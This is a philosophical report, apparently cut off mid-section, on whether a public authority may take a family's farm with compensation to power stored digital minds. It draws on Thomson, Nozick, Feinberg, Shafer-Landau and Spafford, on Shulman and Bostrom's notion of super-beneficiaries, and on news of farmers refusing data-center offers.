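# Taking human property for the benefit of digital minds, with compensation

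## The question and the ideas it rests on

A compensated taking transfers property without the owner's consent and pays the owner for the loss. Governments take land this way for roads, railways and power lines, under a power that American law calls eminent domain. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about when such takings are permissible and what the owner should receive. The same questions would arise for digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and have interests that matter morally. Such minds might gain far more well-being from land, energy and money than humans do, so someone might propose taking human property for their benefit and compensating the owners.

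Suppose a family owns a farm with a large supply of electric power. A public authority wants the site for a computing center that would run a very large number of happy digital minds. The minds already exist as stored software, but there isn't enough power to run them, and no other site is suitable. (If they did not yet exist, the case would also raise the separate question of whether anyone has a reason to create happy beings.) The authority offers the family a generous price, and the family refuses. May the authority take the farm anyway if it pays for it?

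The owners in this case have real counterparts. *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Ida Huddleston and her daughter, Delsia Bare, refused more than $26 million for their farmland outside Maysville, Kentucky. An unnamed company wanted the land for an AI data center and offered between $48,000 and $60,000 an acre, eight to ten times the roughly $6,000 that farmland sells for in the county. *Farmers increasingly rejecting data center bids for land* (Farm Policy News, 2026) describes another Kentucky farmer, Tim Grosser, who refused $10 million for 250 acres. These examples show that some owners will refuse offers far above the market price, but the parallel covers only the owners, because nobody proposed these data centers for the sake of the software inside them.

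### Claims, holdings and full compensation

A holding is anything that a person owns or is entitled to control, such as a farm, a home, savings or a share of an energy supply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, to own something is to have a right to it. The rights that matter most here are claims. A claim is a right against another party, who has a corresponding duty to the holder. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, takes this definition from the legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld, along with his example of land. A has a claim against B that B stay off A's land exactly when B has a duty to A to stay off it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same definition, with the example of an employee's claim to wages.

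Hohfeld distinguished claims from privileges. To have a privilege of doing something is to have no duty not to do it. The family has a privilege of plowing its field because it owes nobody a duty not to. The obstacle to the taking is the family's claim that the authority keep out. The privilege alone would not protect the farm, because, as Thomson stresses, a privilege does not entail any claim that others not interfere.

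Thomson's definition leaves open whether nonhuman things can have claims. Writers on digital minds often say that such minds would have strong "claims" to resources, but they usually mean only that there would be strong moral reason to give resources to beings who benefit so much from them. The case for a compensated taking requires only this looser sense. If the minds had a claim in Hohfeld's sense against the family to this particular farm, the family would already have a duty to hand it over, and the authority would be collecting what the family owed.

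The political philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, supplies the definition of full compensation. A payment fully compensates a person for an act if and only if the person, with the act done and the payment received, is no worse off than if nobody had done the act or paid anything. If *u* stands for the family's own ranking of outcomes, a sum *m* is full compensation for the farm when

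*u*(farm taken, *m* received) ≥ *u*(farm kept, nothing received).

Because the ranking is the family's own, the market price isn't necessarily full compensation. A payment of $6,000 an acre fully compensates an owner who would have been content to sell at that price. An owner deeply attached to the place needs more, and for some owners there may be no *m* that satisfies the inequality. Nozick also noticed that the right-hand side is hard to specify. If the farm was already failing, the baseline could be the family's position on the day of the taking or the worse position it was heading toward. He tentatively assumed that the person harmed takes sensible steps to limit the loss, so the payment covers only what a reasonably prudent owner would have lost.

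### Why digital minds might gain so much

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The term replaces Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose. Utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, seems to require everyone to give this creature everything. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, four of which apply directly to the farm.

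The simplest idea concerns the cost of living. A digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine, and the price of the hardware that runs it will probably fall well below the cost of supporting a human body. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that ratio of 120 to 1, the energy that sustains a family of five would sustain 600 digital minds for the same length of time. These figures are illustrations, not measurements.

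Anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations grow over centuries. It would stop growing only when something else, such as energy or land, ran out. Meeting the needs of one generation of copies would therefore not end the demand for farms.

Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people. A mind running a thousand times faster would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Extra speed requires extra hardware, at first roughly in proportion, so it does not reduce the resources needed for each year of experience, but it does let one individual use more of them. Doubling a digital mind's hardware could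 nearly double its experience, whereas doubling a comfortable person's income does not double their lifespan. This matters to people who think we have reason to benefit existing beings but no reason to create new ones, since the idle minds in the farm case could use almost any amount of power without being copied.

Hedonic range is the most speculative of the four. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave animals pains more intense than their pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire but can never gain as much from one meal. Engineers would not be under this constraint, so they might build minds whose pleasures are at least as intense as the worst human suffering.

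Hedonic range matters only if pleasure is part of well-being, while cost of living matters on almost any view that gives digital minds moral status and gives any weight to costs. Given all nine routes, Shulman and Bostrom consider it fairly robust that a mature technology could produce vastly more welfare per unit of resources in digital minds than in humans.

Shulman and Bostrom also describe what two families of moral theory imply for human property. A simple utilitarian would transfer everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they produce more good, often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional and giving away other people's as forbidden. They favor a compromise, such as a division that leaves humans 0.01% of a vastly larger stock of resources.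 A compensated taking is a different compromise, in which property can be taken even if the owner refuses, but the owner is compensated to protect their interests.

### What is known about digital minds

No one has shown that any existing computer system has welfare. Derek Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now. He thinks current AI systems matter morally in their own right only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in a non-obvious way.

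The best evidence of expert opinion is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters carried out in February and March 2025. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the probability that someone will have created one at 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously. Respondents leaned only slightly toward expecting digital minds to have good lives, and a fifth expected their welfare to be negative on balance. The happiness of the minds in the farm case is therefore an assumption about how their makers design and treat them.

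The respondents were mostly skeptical about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The most common answer was 0%, the median 7.5% and the mean 23.1%. Skeptics pointed to technical barriers and the lack of any commercial reason to build such minds. They also doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, and some doubted that "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything. Others argued that nothing obviously caps the welfare of a digital mind, and that even a few super-beneficiaries could account for most of the total.

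These answers weaken the farm case less than they might seem to, because the survey question concerned the welfare capacity of each individual mind, while Shulman and Bostrom's definition concerns efficiency. A mind that is no happier than a contented human but costs 1/120 as much to run is a super-beneficiary by their definition, yet falls far below the survey's threshold. The same respondents' median estimates also imply that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind.

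Shiller estimated the number of digital minds in two ways. He added up the likely uses of person-like AI, from virtual friends to office workers, and he separately projected the supply of AI chips and assigned a small share of it to digital minds. For 2035, the first method gives a median of about 250 million, with an upper bound near 20 billion. The second gives about 530 million if chip supply grows moderately and 0.01% of computing capacity goes to digital minds. Shiller counted systems by outward traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, so his totals include systems that may feel nothing. He expects human demand for AI services to limit the numbers through 2050 more than a shortage of computing power will. The scarcity in the farm case would be more likely if people ran digital minds for the minds' own sake, because demand for their services would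 then no longer limit how many there were.

### Purchase, taxation and compensated taking

Property could pass from humans to digital minds by purchase. The owner agrees to a price and waives the claim, so the sale violates no one's rights. In Kentucky, when the Huddlestons refused to sell, the company assembled land from neighbors who were willing. Purchase fails when a site has no substitute and its owner will not sell at any price the buyer can pay.

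Taxation could transfer a great deal of property under a general rule, without compensating each taxpayer for what they lose. Shulman and Bostrom consider a tax-funded universal basic income meant to offset unemployment from advanced AI. If digital minds that multiply quickly had as good a claim to this income as humans, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive.

This report concerns compensated takings, which force an owner to give up a particular piece of property in exchange for a sum meant to match the loss. Such takings already happen for data centers, though not for digital minds. Uko (2026), in *Government can seize private land*, reports that American utilities can use eminent domain to obtain land for the transmission lines that data centers need, subject to state law and the requirement that the land go to public use. CBS News' *Georgia family says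 they're forced to sell home* (2026) describes one such line, for which the utility Georgia Power needs more than 300 parcels. The company expects 70 to 80% of the line's power to help serve data centers. Some homeowners say they must sell or lose their homes to the state.

A sale under that kind of threat falls between a purchase and a taking. Bare told reporters that she signed a short-lived contract to sell her Kentucky land, partly because she feared the company might invoke eminent domain. An owner's signature is weaker evidence of consent when refusing to sell could mean losing the land anyway.

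### The argument for compensated taking

The case for taking the farm can take the form of four premises and a conclusion.

1. Rights to holdings are not absolute. A large enough gain to others can override them, provided that the owner receives full compensation.
2. The gain to the digital minds is large enough.
3. The payment leaves the owners no worse off, by their own ranking, than if they had kept the holding.
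4. The taker will actually pay.
5. Therefore, the taking is permissible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. A simple utilitarian would reach it without premises 3 and 4, because on that view the size of the gain decides the question. The argument is meant for people who think property rights have real but limited weight. Thomson describes the opposing view, that whoever has a duty to respect a right must do so whatever the circumstances and however much is lost by doing so. Someone who holds that view rejects premise 1. Someone who thinks such losses can sometimes outweigh a right may accept it, and may add that a justified taking infringes the family's right without violating it. But to accept premise 1, they must also accept that a large gain and full payment are together sufficient to justify the taking, which is a stronger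 claim than that rights can sometimes be overridden.

Premise 2 requires a large gain to the minds because the family's claim has weight apart from the family's welfare. If only welfare mattered, and the payment really left the family no worse off, any gain to the minds would be enough. A ratio of 120 to 1 in months of life does not settle how much weight the claim has. Because copying can renew the demand for power indefinitely, an argument that justifies taking this farm may also justify taking the next one on the same terms.

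Premise 4 is a prediction about how the taker will behave. It is most likely to hold where courts can force the taker to pay, and least likely where the taker is much more powerful than the owner.

The family's refusal is a reason to doubt premise 3. They may be holding out for a better price, in which case the offer could already be full compensation. The offer may be less than the least they would accept, in which case a larger one would make the premise true. Or there may be no sum they would accept. Huddleston said of her own land, "Money couldn't move what all I've got put in place here." If that is literally true of the family in the farm case, premise 3 is false for every payment the authority could make. An outsider who knows only that the family said no cannot tell which explanation is correct.

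## Infringing a right, violating it, and what is owed afterwards

The argument for taking the farm assumes that the authority may sometimes act against a claim that the family really has. This can seem contradictory. If the authority does nothing wrong by taking the land, it is hard to see how the family had a right to keep the authority out. And if they had no such right, it is hard to see why anyone should pay them. Most philosophers who have written about such cases think the taker should pay, but they disagree about why. The reason affects how much the taker owes and what follows if it never pays.

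### Thomson's distinction

Thomson separated infringing a right from violating it in papers of the 1970s. The philosopher Loren Lomasky quotes her definitions in Chapman's collection *Compensatory Justice* (1991). Suppose someone has a right that a certain thing not happen. Anyone who makes it happen infringes the right, and also violates it if they act wrongly in doing so. A burglar who breaks into a house violates the owner's rights, while a neighbor who breaks in to put out a fire may only infringe them.

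Lomasky worries that these definitions make rights morally irrelevant. Some people who cross a street are jaywalking and others are not, so we can't tell whether someone did wrong just from knowing that they crossed. If infringing a right is like crossing a street, only the words "acts wrongly" in the definitions have moral significance. Thomson therefore has to show that an infringement matters even when it is permissible. She does so in *The Realm of Rights* by examining what the infringer has to do beforehand and afterwards.

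### Two promises and one banana

Thomson's argument starts from a case in which she promises C a banana, later promises D a banana, and then finds that she has only one. Promises give people claims, so C and D each have a claim to a banana. If all claims are absolute, people ought to honor every claim against them. Thomson therefore ought to give both C and D a banana, but she cannot.

This is a contradiction only if "ought" cannot apply to both acts. Thomson treats "I ought to give C a banana" as equivalent to "it is impermissible for me not to give C a banana". If the matching sentence about D were also true, she would be morally required to do two things she cannot do together, and she thinks we do not use the English word "ought" that way.

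Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams and Ruth Marcus, have argued that both sentences can be true. They point to the aftermath, which they call a moral residue. Even if Thomson rightly gives the banana to C, she may feel guilty about D and have to make it up to him, which they think would make no sense unless she also ought to have given D the banana. Thomson traces their argument to an assumption she calls the Simplifying Idea, which is that a moral consideration can matter only by entailing that someone ought to do something. Without that assumption, we can instead say that the promise gave D a claim, and that an unmet claim can require amends even when Thomson was right not to honor it.

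An absolutist could still deny that both people had a claim to a banana. They could say that promises never create claims, but then it would be strange to rely on one. Two subtler replies matter more, because specificationists use them too. Let α be the act of giving C a banana.

- *External condition:* C has a claim that Thomson do α, if and only if she ought to do α.
- *Internal condition:* C has a claim that Thomson do-α-if-and-only-if-she-ought-to-do-α.

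With the external condition, anyone to whom she may break a promise had no claim. With the internal condition, he had a claim, but she satisfies it by acting permissibly, even if she gives him nothing. Thomson objects that both replies reverse the order of explanation, since we need to know what claims people have to work out what we ought to do.

She also argues that neither reply can explain how a decent promiser behaves. A widget maker has contracted to deliver 100 widgets each to companies C and D on Friday, but because of a problem with her supplier she can make only 100. C would lose $1,000 without its widgets, and D would lose $800. The widget maker should warn both companies and try to buy a release from one of them. If there is no time to negotiate, she may deliver to C, but she must then pay for at least part of D's loss. If only C had a claim, D would have no release to sell, and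 she would have no reason to pay D anything.

Thomson extends the argument to land. In her example, B's child falls seriously ill, and the shortest way to the hospital crosses a corner of A's property. B may cross it, even if doing so wrecks plantings on which A's livelihood depends. But B should ask first if there is time, and should otherwise pay for at least some of the damage. B's need makes the crossing permissible, but it does not make it fair for A to bear the whole cost. Thomson concludes that A had a claim that B stay off the land, although it is false that B ought to have stayed off.

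A Minnesota court decided a similar case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, in 1910. In Thomson's slightly simplified version, a shipowner had agreed to leave a dock by ten o'clock. A sudden storm made sailing dangerous, so he stayed, and the waves slammed the ship against the dock. The court found that he had acted prudently but still had to pay for the damage. The judges compared the case with public necessity, which may require taking private property for public purposes but also requires compensation. The authority that wants the farm could cite the same comparison, although the shipowner faced an emergency and the authority may not.

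### The duties that remain

The duty to seek a release applies when there is time and the right-holder can be reached and can respond rationally. Asking someone who is drugged or confused is pointless, because their agreement would not release anyone. Thomson thinks the right-holder may ask a reasonable price for the release, but not an extortionate one. She requires someone in the widget maker's position to make an honest attempt to reach an arrangement. The authority has made such an attempt if its offer to the family was serious.

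The duty to compensate applies when the infringement causes a loss and no one has agreed to a release. Thomson thinks the duty lapses if the loss is trivial, or if nothing could make the loss good, as when someone dies. It may not cover a loss that no reasonable person would have expected. For example, if a student bets his house and car on Thomson being in her office at four o'clock and she fails to appear, she is not liable for them. The duty also depends on whether the victim can absorb the cost much more easily than the infringer, whether insurance can cover it, and whether the infringer was at fault, although an infringer who was not at fault may still owe compensation.

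An infringer may owe an explanation even when there is no harm to compensate. If B crosses A's meadow without damaging it, Thomson suggests that B would do well to tell A later, since the land is A's. Kiesewetter (2023), in *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number*, gives a fuller account of this duty. Alan has promised to help Belma move house, but his child falls ill and he stays at home. Kiesewetter thinks Alan should explain himself and express regret for failing to do what he owed her, which differs from the regret anyone might feel about Belma's bad day. An apology may be too much to ask if it means admitting that he acted wrongly.

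Thomson would reserve guilt for people who were at fault for the infringement, could have sought a release but did not try, or could compensate but do not. Someone who was faultless throughout and caused a loss that nothing can compensate for has reason for deep regret, but not for guilt.

One of Thomson's qualifications is a problem for the argument for taking the farm. She holds that when the sick child is B's own, B may not make A pay for the rescue. If the child is someone else's, she thinks we may well feel that A should share the cost with B, but she still denies that B may make others pay in full for B's altruism. The authority is like someone rescuing another person's child, because the farm's power would go to the digital minds. Her account may therefore leave the family bearing part of the loss, whereas premise 1 requires full compensation. Anyone who insists on full compensation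 needs a further reason, which might be that the minds, who gain from the taking, should cover whatever the authority does not.

### Feinberg's cabin

The best-known example in this debate comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1977 lecture, *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. A backpacker is high in the mountains when an unexpected blizzard puts his life in danger. He finds an empty cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter, breaks a window and shelters there for three days until the storm passes. He eats the owner's food and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. Feinberg holds that the backpacker is justified in doing all of this but still infringes the owner's rights. As evidence, he notes that it would be fitting for the backpacker to thank the owner afterwards and express regret for the damage, and that almost everyone would agree he owes compensation.

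Lomasky tests this verdict by changing the story. In one version, a sign on the door forbids entry, whatever the emergency. He thinks the backpacker may go in anyway, so the permission cannot rest on a guess that the owner would have agreed. In another, the backpacker is a thrill-seeker who heads into the mountains whenever he hears that a storm is coming, and this is the forty-third cabin he has broken into. Lomasky says this backpacker violates the owner's rights, even though he would otherwise die and pays generously every time, because he could reasonably have avoided the danger. In a third version, a commercial shelter next door charges a high but fair price. The backpacker must pay it, and he would wrong the cabin's owner by breaking in even if he later paid triple damages.

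These variations suggest conditions for taking the farm. The assumption that no other site is suitable plays the same role as the lack of a commercial shelter, and the authority should have to show that it is true. The thrill-seeker case suggests that it may also matter how the digital minds came to be waiting for power. If their makers created and stored them knowing that there was nowhere to run them, and expected to rely on someone else's farm, Lomasky's reasoning counts against letting those makers take it. His reasoning counts less clearly against an authority that had no part in creating the minds, and the minds themselves did not choose to be put in this position.

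The backpacker will die without the cabin, but it is unclear whether a stored mind that no one is running is in danger of anything. Danny Frederick's blog post *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* argues that a net social benefit isn't enough to make the break-in permissible, and that only another duty can override the duty to respect the owner's right. In the cabin case, he thinks this is the backpacker's duty to herself. By that standard, the authority would need a duty to power the minds, and a large benefit to them would not be enough.

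Kiesewetter reaches a related conclusion from the way promises work. If someone invites Alan to the theater on the day he has promised to help Belma, a conscientious Alan does not weigh the pleasure of the play against his promise, even if he learns that a second, equally good play will follow. Kiesewetter infers that reasons of this kind, including ordinary reasons to benefit people, cannot outweigh a promise however many of them there are, and he thinks the same is true of property rights. On this view, if the case for taking the farm is only that the minds would enjoy being run, it is no stronger for a million minds than for ten. Kiesewetter does think that the number of individuals matters when each has a right to be saved. The case for taking the farm therefore depends largely on whether running a stored mind is more like rescuing someone or more like doing them a favor.

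### Rights with exceptions built in

In 1995 the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, restated the cabin case as four claims that cannot all be true.

1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty not to use it without permission.
3. So it is impermissible for anyone else to use it without permission.
4. But it is permissible for the hiker to use it without permission.

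Thomson accepts 1, 2 and 4. She has to deny that 3 follows from 2, because she thinks a person can owe someone a duty and still be permitted not to perform it. Shafer-Landau finds this hard to accept, because he thinks having a full-fledged duty not to do something just means being forbidden to do it. He gives up 1 instead. On his view, no one may ever override the owner's right, but that right never applied against hikers in mortal danger. This is specificationism, the view that a fully stated right already contains its exceptions.

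In *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, Spafford (2025) distinguishes Shafer-Landau's version from one he attributes to Christopher Heath Wellman. Shafer-Landau puts the exception inside the content of the right, so the owner always has a claim that hikers not use the cabin unless their lives depend on it. For Wellman, the content of the right includes no exception, but the right exists only under certain conditions, so the owner loses the claim against a hiker once her life depends on the cabin. These positions correspond to Thomson's internal and external conditions.

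Feinberg objected that no one has stated any right in full, so specificationists cannot tell us which rights we have. Shafer-Landau replies that we can know most of what a right covers without knowing all of it, and that a right can exist even if no one could list its exceptions. This seems to answer the objection, and infringement theorists cannot list in advance every case in which infringing a right is permissible either.

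Thomson's objection is harder to answer. We want to explain why it is wrong to break into someone's cabin by saying that the owner has a right to it. But if we have to work out when breaking in is wrong before we can say what the right covers, we can't use the right to explain the wrong. Shafer-Landau responds that the exceptions may be few and general, such as mortal danger, in which case we can state the right first and then apply it. Hard cases may force us to revise it, but that is true of principles in every area of ethics. He adds that infringement theorists have a similar problem. On their view, knowing that the owner has a right is not enough to settle whether the hiker may enter, because they must also weigh her need against the owner's interests. Shafer-Landau's reply succeeds if the list of exceptions is short. If specificationists have to add a new clause for each new case, Thomson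 is right that the clauses merely record conclusions reached in some other way.

A third objection is that an owner shouldn't lose a right because a stranger's circumstances change. The owner bought the cabin lawfully and has done nothing to forfeit it. Shafer-Landau can reply that the owner keeps the right she always had, but bad luck has put her in a situation it doesn't cover. The objection is harder for Wellman to answer, because on his version the owner does lose her claim when the blizzard begins.

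### Whether compensation proves an infringement

The most discussed objection is that the hiker owes compensation, from which Thomson and Feinberg infer that she infringed a right. If she had infringed no right, they argue, nothing would explain the debt.

Shafer-Landau denies that infringing a right and owing compensation are so closely connected. Someone can owe money without having infringed a right, as a driver does after filling up at a gas station. Someone can also infringe a right without owing anything, as when he runs across a lawn to save a drowning child. If considerations other than infringement help determine when people owe compensation, specificationists can appeal to them too. One such consideration may be the bad effects of letting people take things without paying.

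Neither example is decisive. The driver owes money because the station offered to sell its gas at a posted price, whereas no one offered to sell the cabin's furniture. The lawn example is consistent with Thomson's view that an infringer owes no compensation where there is no loss. But Shafer-Landau is right that the hiker's debt alone doesn't prove that she infringed a right. It shows only that her need did not make it fair for the owner to bear the loss, which a specificationist can also accept.

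Phillip Montague goes further and denies that the hiker owes anything. As Lomasky reports, Montague finds it extremely implausible that a vandal and a person who acted permissibly should both owe compensation for the same damage. Lomasky disagrees. He thinks people have reason to respect one another's holdings because this lets everyone pursue their own projects, but that this reason gives way when someone would die as a result. Once the storm has passed, the hiker again has reason to respect the owner's holdings, and she does so by compensating the owner for what she used. On this account, she pays to restore a relationship between equals, so her debt implies no blame.

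Kiesewetter defends the infringement view without relying on compensation. Suppose Belma hears that Alan's child is ill and releases him from his promise. Her release cancels something, even though Alan already had good enough reason to stay at home. If the promise had stopped binding him when the child fell ill, she would have had nothing to cancel. Kiesewetter thinks the other marks of a right also survive the child's illness, since Alan still owes it to Belma in particular to keep his promise, and breaking it still calls for repair. An absolutist could call what remains a "claim" and reserve the word "right" for claims that nothing outweighs. Kiesewetter replies that this changes only the vocabulary. His argument seems stronger than the one from compensation, because a specificationist who explains payment by its good effects has no equally simple explanation of what Belma gives up.

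The debate remains unresolved. John Oberdiek (2004), in *Lost in Moral Space*, tried to rebut Thomson's reasons for distinguishing infringements from violations. Andrew Botterell (2008), in *In Defence of Infringement*, argued that the rebuttal failed, and Oberdiek stood by it in a published reply.

### A right not to go unpaid

Another way out of the puzzle is to build payment into the right. As Frederick describes it, Gerald Gaus holds that the blizzard transforms the owner's right. She normally has a right that no one raid her cabin. During the emergency she has only what Gaus calls a liability-right, a right that no one raid it *without paying her compensation*. A hiker who pays has therefore respected the owner's right in full. (The legal idea of a liability rule, which lets people take something if they pay a set price, has a similar structure.)

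Frederick concedes that Gaus's theory and the infringement theory can have the same implications for every act. Both allow the hiker to enter and require her to pay. But he objects that Gaus misdescribes what happens between the two people. On the infringement theory, the hiker wrongs the owner by breaking in, though permissibly, and then puts things right, whereas on Gaus's theory there is never anything to put right. Frederick also points out that, on Gaus's theory, an owner still waiting for the money would not yet know whether anyone had wronged her.

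In the comments on the post, Mark Friedman asks why a specificationist couldn't add an apology to the right as well. Frederick answers that Wellman already makes additions of this kind. Wellman gives the cabin owner a "compensation right", and if the hiker is too poor to pay, a "latent compensation right" that she must honor if she ever has the money. Frederick compares these rights to the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to save the theory that planets move in circles, since each addition solves one problem and explains nothing else. The infringement theory needs only the ordinary property right and the familiar idea that people who infringe rights should make amends.

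Thomson has a different objection to treating claims as options to perform or pay. If she has promised to do something, she normally ought to do it, and breaking the promise and covering the losses is not good enough. This would refute the view that *all* property rights are rights to be paid. It does not count against Gaus's view of the cabin, because he thinks the right changes only in an emergency. On his view, the family with the farm keeps its ordinary right to refuse unless the minds' need for power is enough like an emergency to change that right.

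On either theory, the owner may have no right to resist. Frederick argues that if the hiker is permitted to enter, the owner is not permitted to keep her out. If he is at home and turns her away, he acts wrongly and owes her an apology, while she owes him for what she uses. By the same reasoning, if taking the farm is permissible, the family would act wrongly by barring the gate. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to doubt that the taking is permissible.

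### Spafford's challenge

Spafford argues against the thesis that whoever infringes a claim acquires a duty, which no one else has, to compensate the claimholder for at least part of the loss. He tests it on people who infringe claims blamelessly. In one case, an unforeseeable computer glitch sends a man an email from a woman's account, asking and permitting him to do something. He does it, and she suffers a great loss. In another, a woman's car breaks down, and she approaches a stranger for help. Unknown to her, her identical twin is on a killing spree. The stranger has seen the twin's picture on the news, mistakes the woman for her, and knocks her unconscious. Spafford thinks that three plausible statements conflict in these cases.

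1. The person who acts wrongs the claimholder.
2. Anyone who infringes a claim has a special duty to compensate the claimholder.
3. It would be unfair to make a blameless person bear the cost, and no acceptable theory of rights implies such unfairness.

Spafford rejects the suggestion that the claimholders had no claim. His reasons are that they did nothing to give it up and that the acts still seem impermissible. Renée Jorgensen has argued that the blameless person should pay, because leaving the cost with the victim would be even less fair. Spafford replies that sharing the cost is another option, and concludes that we should give up statement 2.

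Spafford draws support from luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust unless they correspond to certain choices by the people who are worse off. Suppose a coyote escapes from a zoo and bites a woman running in a safe part of the city. She couldn't have foreseen it, so luck egalitarians would not leave her to bear the whole loss. If the bite lowers her well-being by *x* units and there is one other person, who is otherwise equally well off, each should bear a loss of *x*/2. Spafford argues that losses from blameless infringements should be shared in the same way. A duty to compensate would make the blameless infringer bear the loss alone, so anyone who accepts that duty must reject this form of luck egalitarianism. Spafford still accepts a duty to apologize, which distinguishes wronging someone from merely causing a loss.

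The trilemma is weaker than it looks, because the unfairness Spafford describes comes from making the blameless person bear the full cost, while the duty as he states it requires only partial compensation. A defender of the duty could accept that the man who trusted the email should pay half and still say that he has a special duty to pay it. The defender and Spafford would then disagree only when there are bystanders, since Spafford would divide the loss among them too.

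Spafford has a better point against John Gardner's explanation of why infringers have to pay. Gardner argued that the reason behind a duty survives a breach and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. On this view, a passenger who forgets to pay her bus fare should mail a check because the bus company still needs to be paid. Spafford observes that every other passenger also has a reason to want the company paid, so Gardner's account doesn't explain why the passenger who forgot is the one who owes the money.

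Unlike the man with the email, the authority knows the family has refused and can foresee the loss. Spafford's version of luck egalitarianism protects people from bearing a cost alone when they had no evidence that they would cause it, and the authority has plenty. If foreseeability is what matters, his argument doesn't apply to deliberate takings. But he also speaks of blame, and he treats people as blameless when their evidence suggests that they are acting permissibly. A well-informed authority carrying out a permissible taking would be blameless in that sense, and so would Feinberg's backpacker. On this reading the argument does apply to both, but statement 3 loses most of its appeal, because it is hardly unfair to charge someone for a cost that they knowingly imposed for the sake of a gain.

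Even if Spafford is right, the family might still be compensated. He considers an act that gives one person a gain of *y* and another a smaller loss of *x*. The two start out equal, and neither has made a choice that would justify inequality. Egalitarians would first use the gain to cover the loss and then split the remainder, leaving each person better off by (*y* − *x*)/2. If the gain were 10 and the loss 4, each would be better off by 3. The family would then receive more than full compensation. But this result depends on the parties starting out equal. A family that owns a valuable farm and a mind that has never been switched on are not equally well off, and an egalitarian might direct most of the gain to the mind.

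### What the authority owes the farm family

Suppose the taking is permissible and the family would need $10 million to be no worse off. On Thomson's account, the authority owes them a serious attempt to buy the farm first and, if that fails, at least part of the $10 million. It owes this because the family had a claim to the land and other people's need does not make it fair for the family to bear the full cost. Feinberg would expect gratitude and regret as well as money. Kiesewetter would expect the authority to explain its decision to the family and to regret not doing what it owed them, recognizing this as its own failure.

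Shafer-Landau holds that a permissible taking infringes no right, so any payment must be justified on other grounds, which also determine the amount. For example, if the authority should pay because people stop investing in land that others can take for free, it owes whatever sum keeps them investing, which could be more or less than $10 million. Wellman would replace the family's right to the land with a right to compensation. If the authority went bankrupt, that right would be dormant until the authority had money again. Spafford would have the authority apologize, and if his argument applies to deliberate takings, he would use equality to decide how much the family receives and who pays.

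If the authority takes the family's farm and never pays, Gaus would say that the family had a right not to lose the land without payment, and that the authority has now infringed it. Thomson would say that the authority infringed the family's claim on the day it took the land, and that refusing to pay when it can is a further wrong, which makes guilt appropriate.

The accounts also apply to a family that no sum could satisfy. Thomson accepts that some losses cannot be compensated, and she does not blame people for failing to compensate for them. If the taking was permissible on other grounds, the authority would owe such a family whatever repair was possible, and could only regret the loss it could not repair.

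## Whether payment can justify a taking or only repair it

In the cabin case, the blizzard makes the break-in permissible, and the backpacker pays afterwards to repair the owner's loss. Under premise 1 of the argument for taking the farm, full compensation also helps make the taking permissible, so a gain too small to justify an unpaid taking might justify a paid one. The two roles are easy to confuse because a single payment could serve both. But if payment can only repair a loss, the authority must justify the taking on other grounds before the size of its offer matters.

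### Compensation before and after the act

Hayenhjelm's *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* distinguishes apologetic from non-apologetic compensation. Apologetic compensation expresses regret and an intention not to repeat the act, through money, goods or services. Non-apologetic compensation covers the loss without any admission of wrong. In one of her examples, a child breaks an antique gramophone and offers the owner an entire seashell collection. The shells do not come close to covering the damage, but the owner can easily accept them as an apology. By contrast, members of the Bullingdon Club, a student dining club, reputedly wrecked restaurants after their annual dinners and paid generously for the damage. They did this for years, so their payments expressed no remorse.

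Hayenhjelm argues that apologetic compensation can right a past wrong. Compensation offered beforehand can only be non-apologetic, presumably because nobody can sincerely regret an act they are still planning. Such an offer may persuade the owner to agree, but she thinks it justifies nothing on its own. She writes about activities that impose risks on people, but her reasoning extends to the farm, where the authority tried to win the family's agreement with its offer and failed.

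An authority that expects to need more farms cannot honestly promise, after taking one, never to take another. Hayenhjelm allows for a narrower kind of regret. A community that has agreed to build a nuclear power plant can regret exposing the plant's neighbors to extra risk without regretting the plant, provided it makes sure other risky policies do not fall on the same people. The authority could likewise regret that the burden fell on this family and promise never to choose them again.

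This argument shows at most that payment alone does not justify a taking. Premise 1 combines payment with a large gain to others, and the best support for that combination is Thomson's discussion of weighing claims against gains.

### How payment might lower the bar

Thomson would allow someone to kick a man in the shin to save four lives, but she would not allow a surgeon to cut a man up for the same net gain. Her reason is that the second man's claim is more stringent.

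- *The Tradeoff Idea:* infringing a claim is permissible if and only if it would be sufficiently better for those who gain from it than respecting the claim would be for the claim holder.
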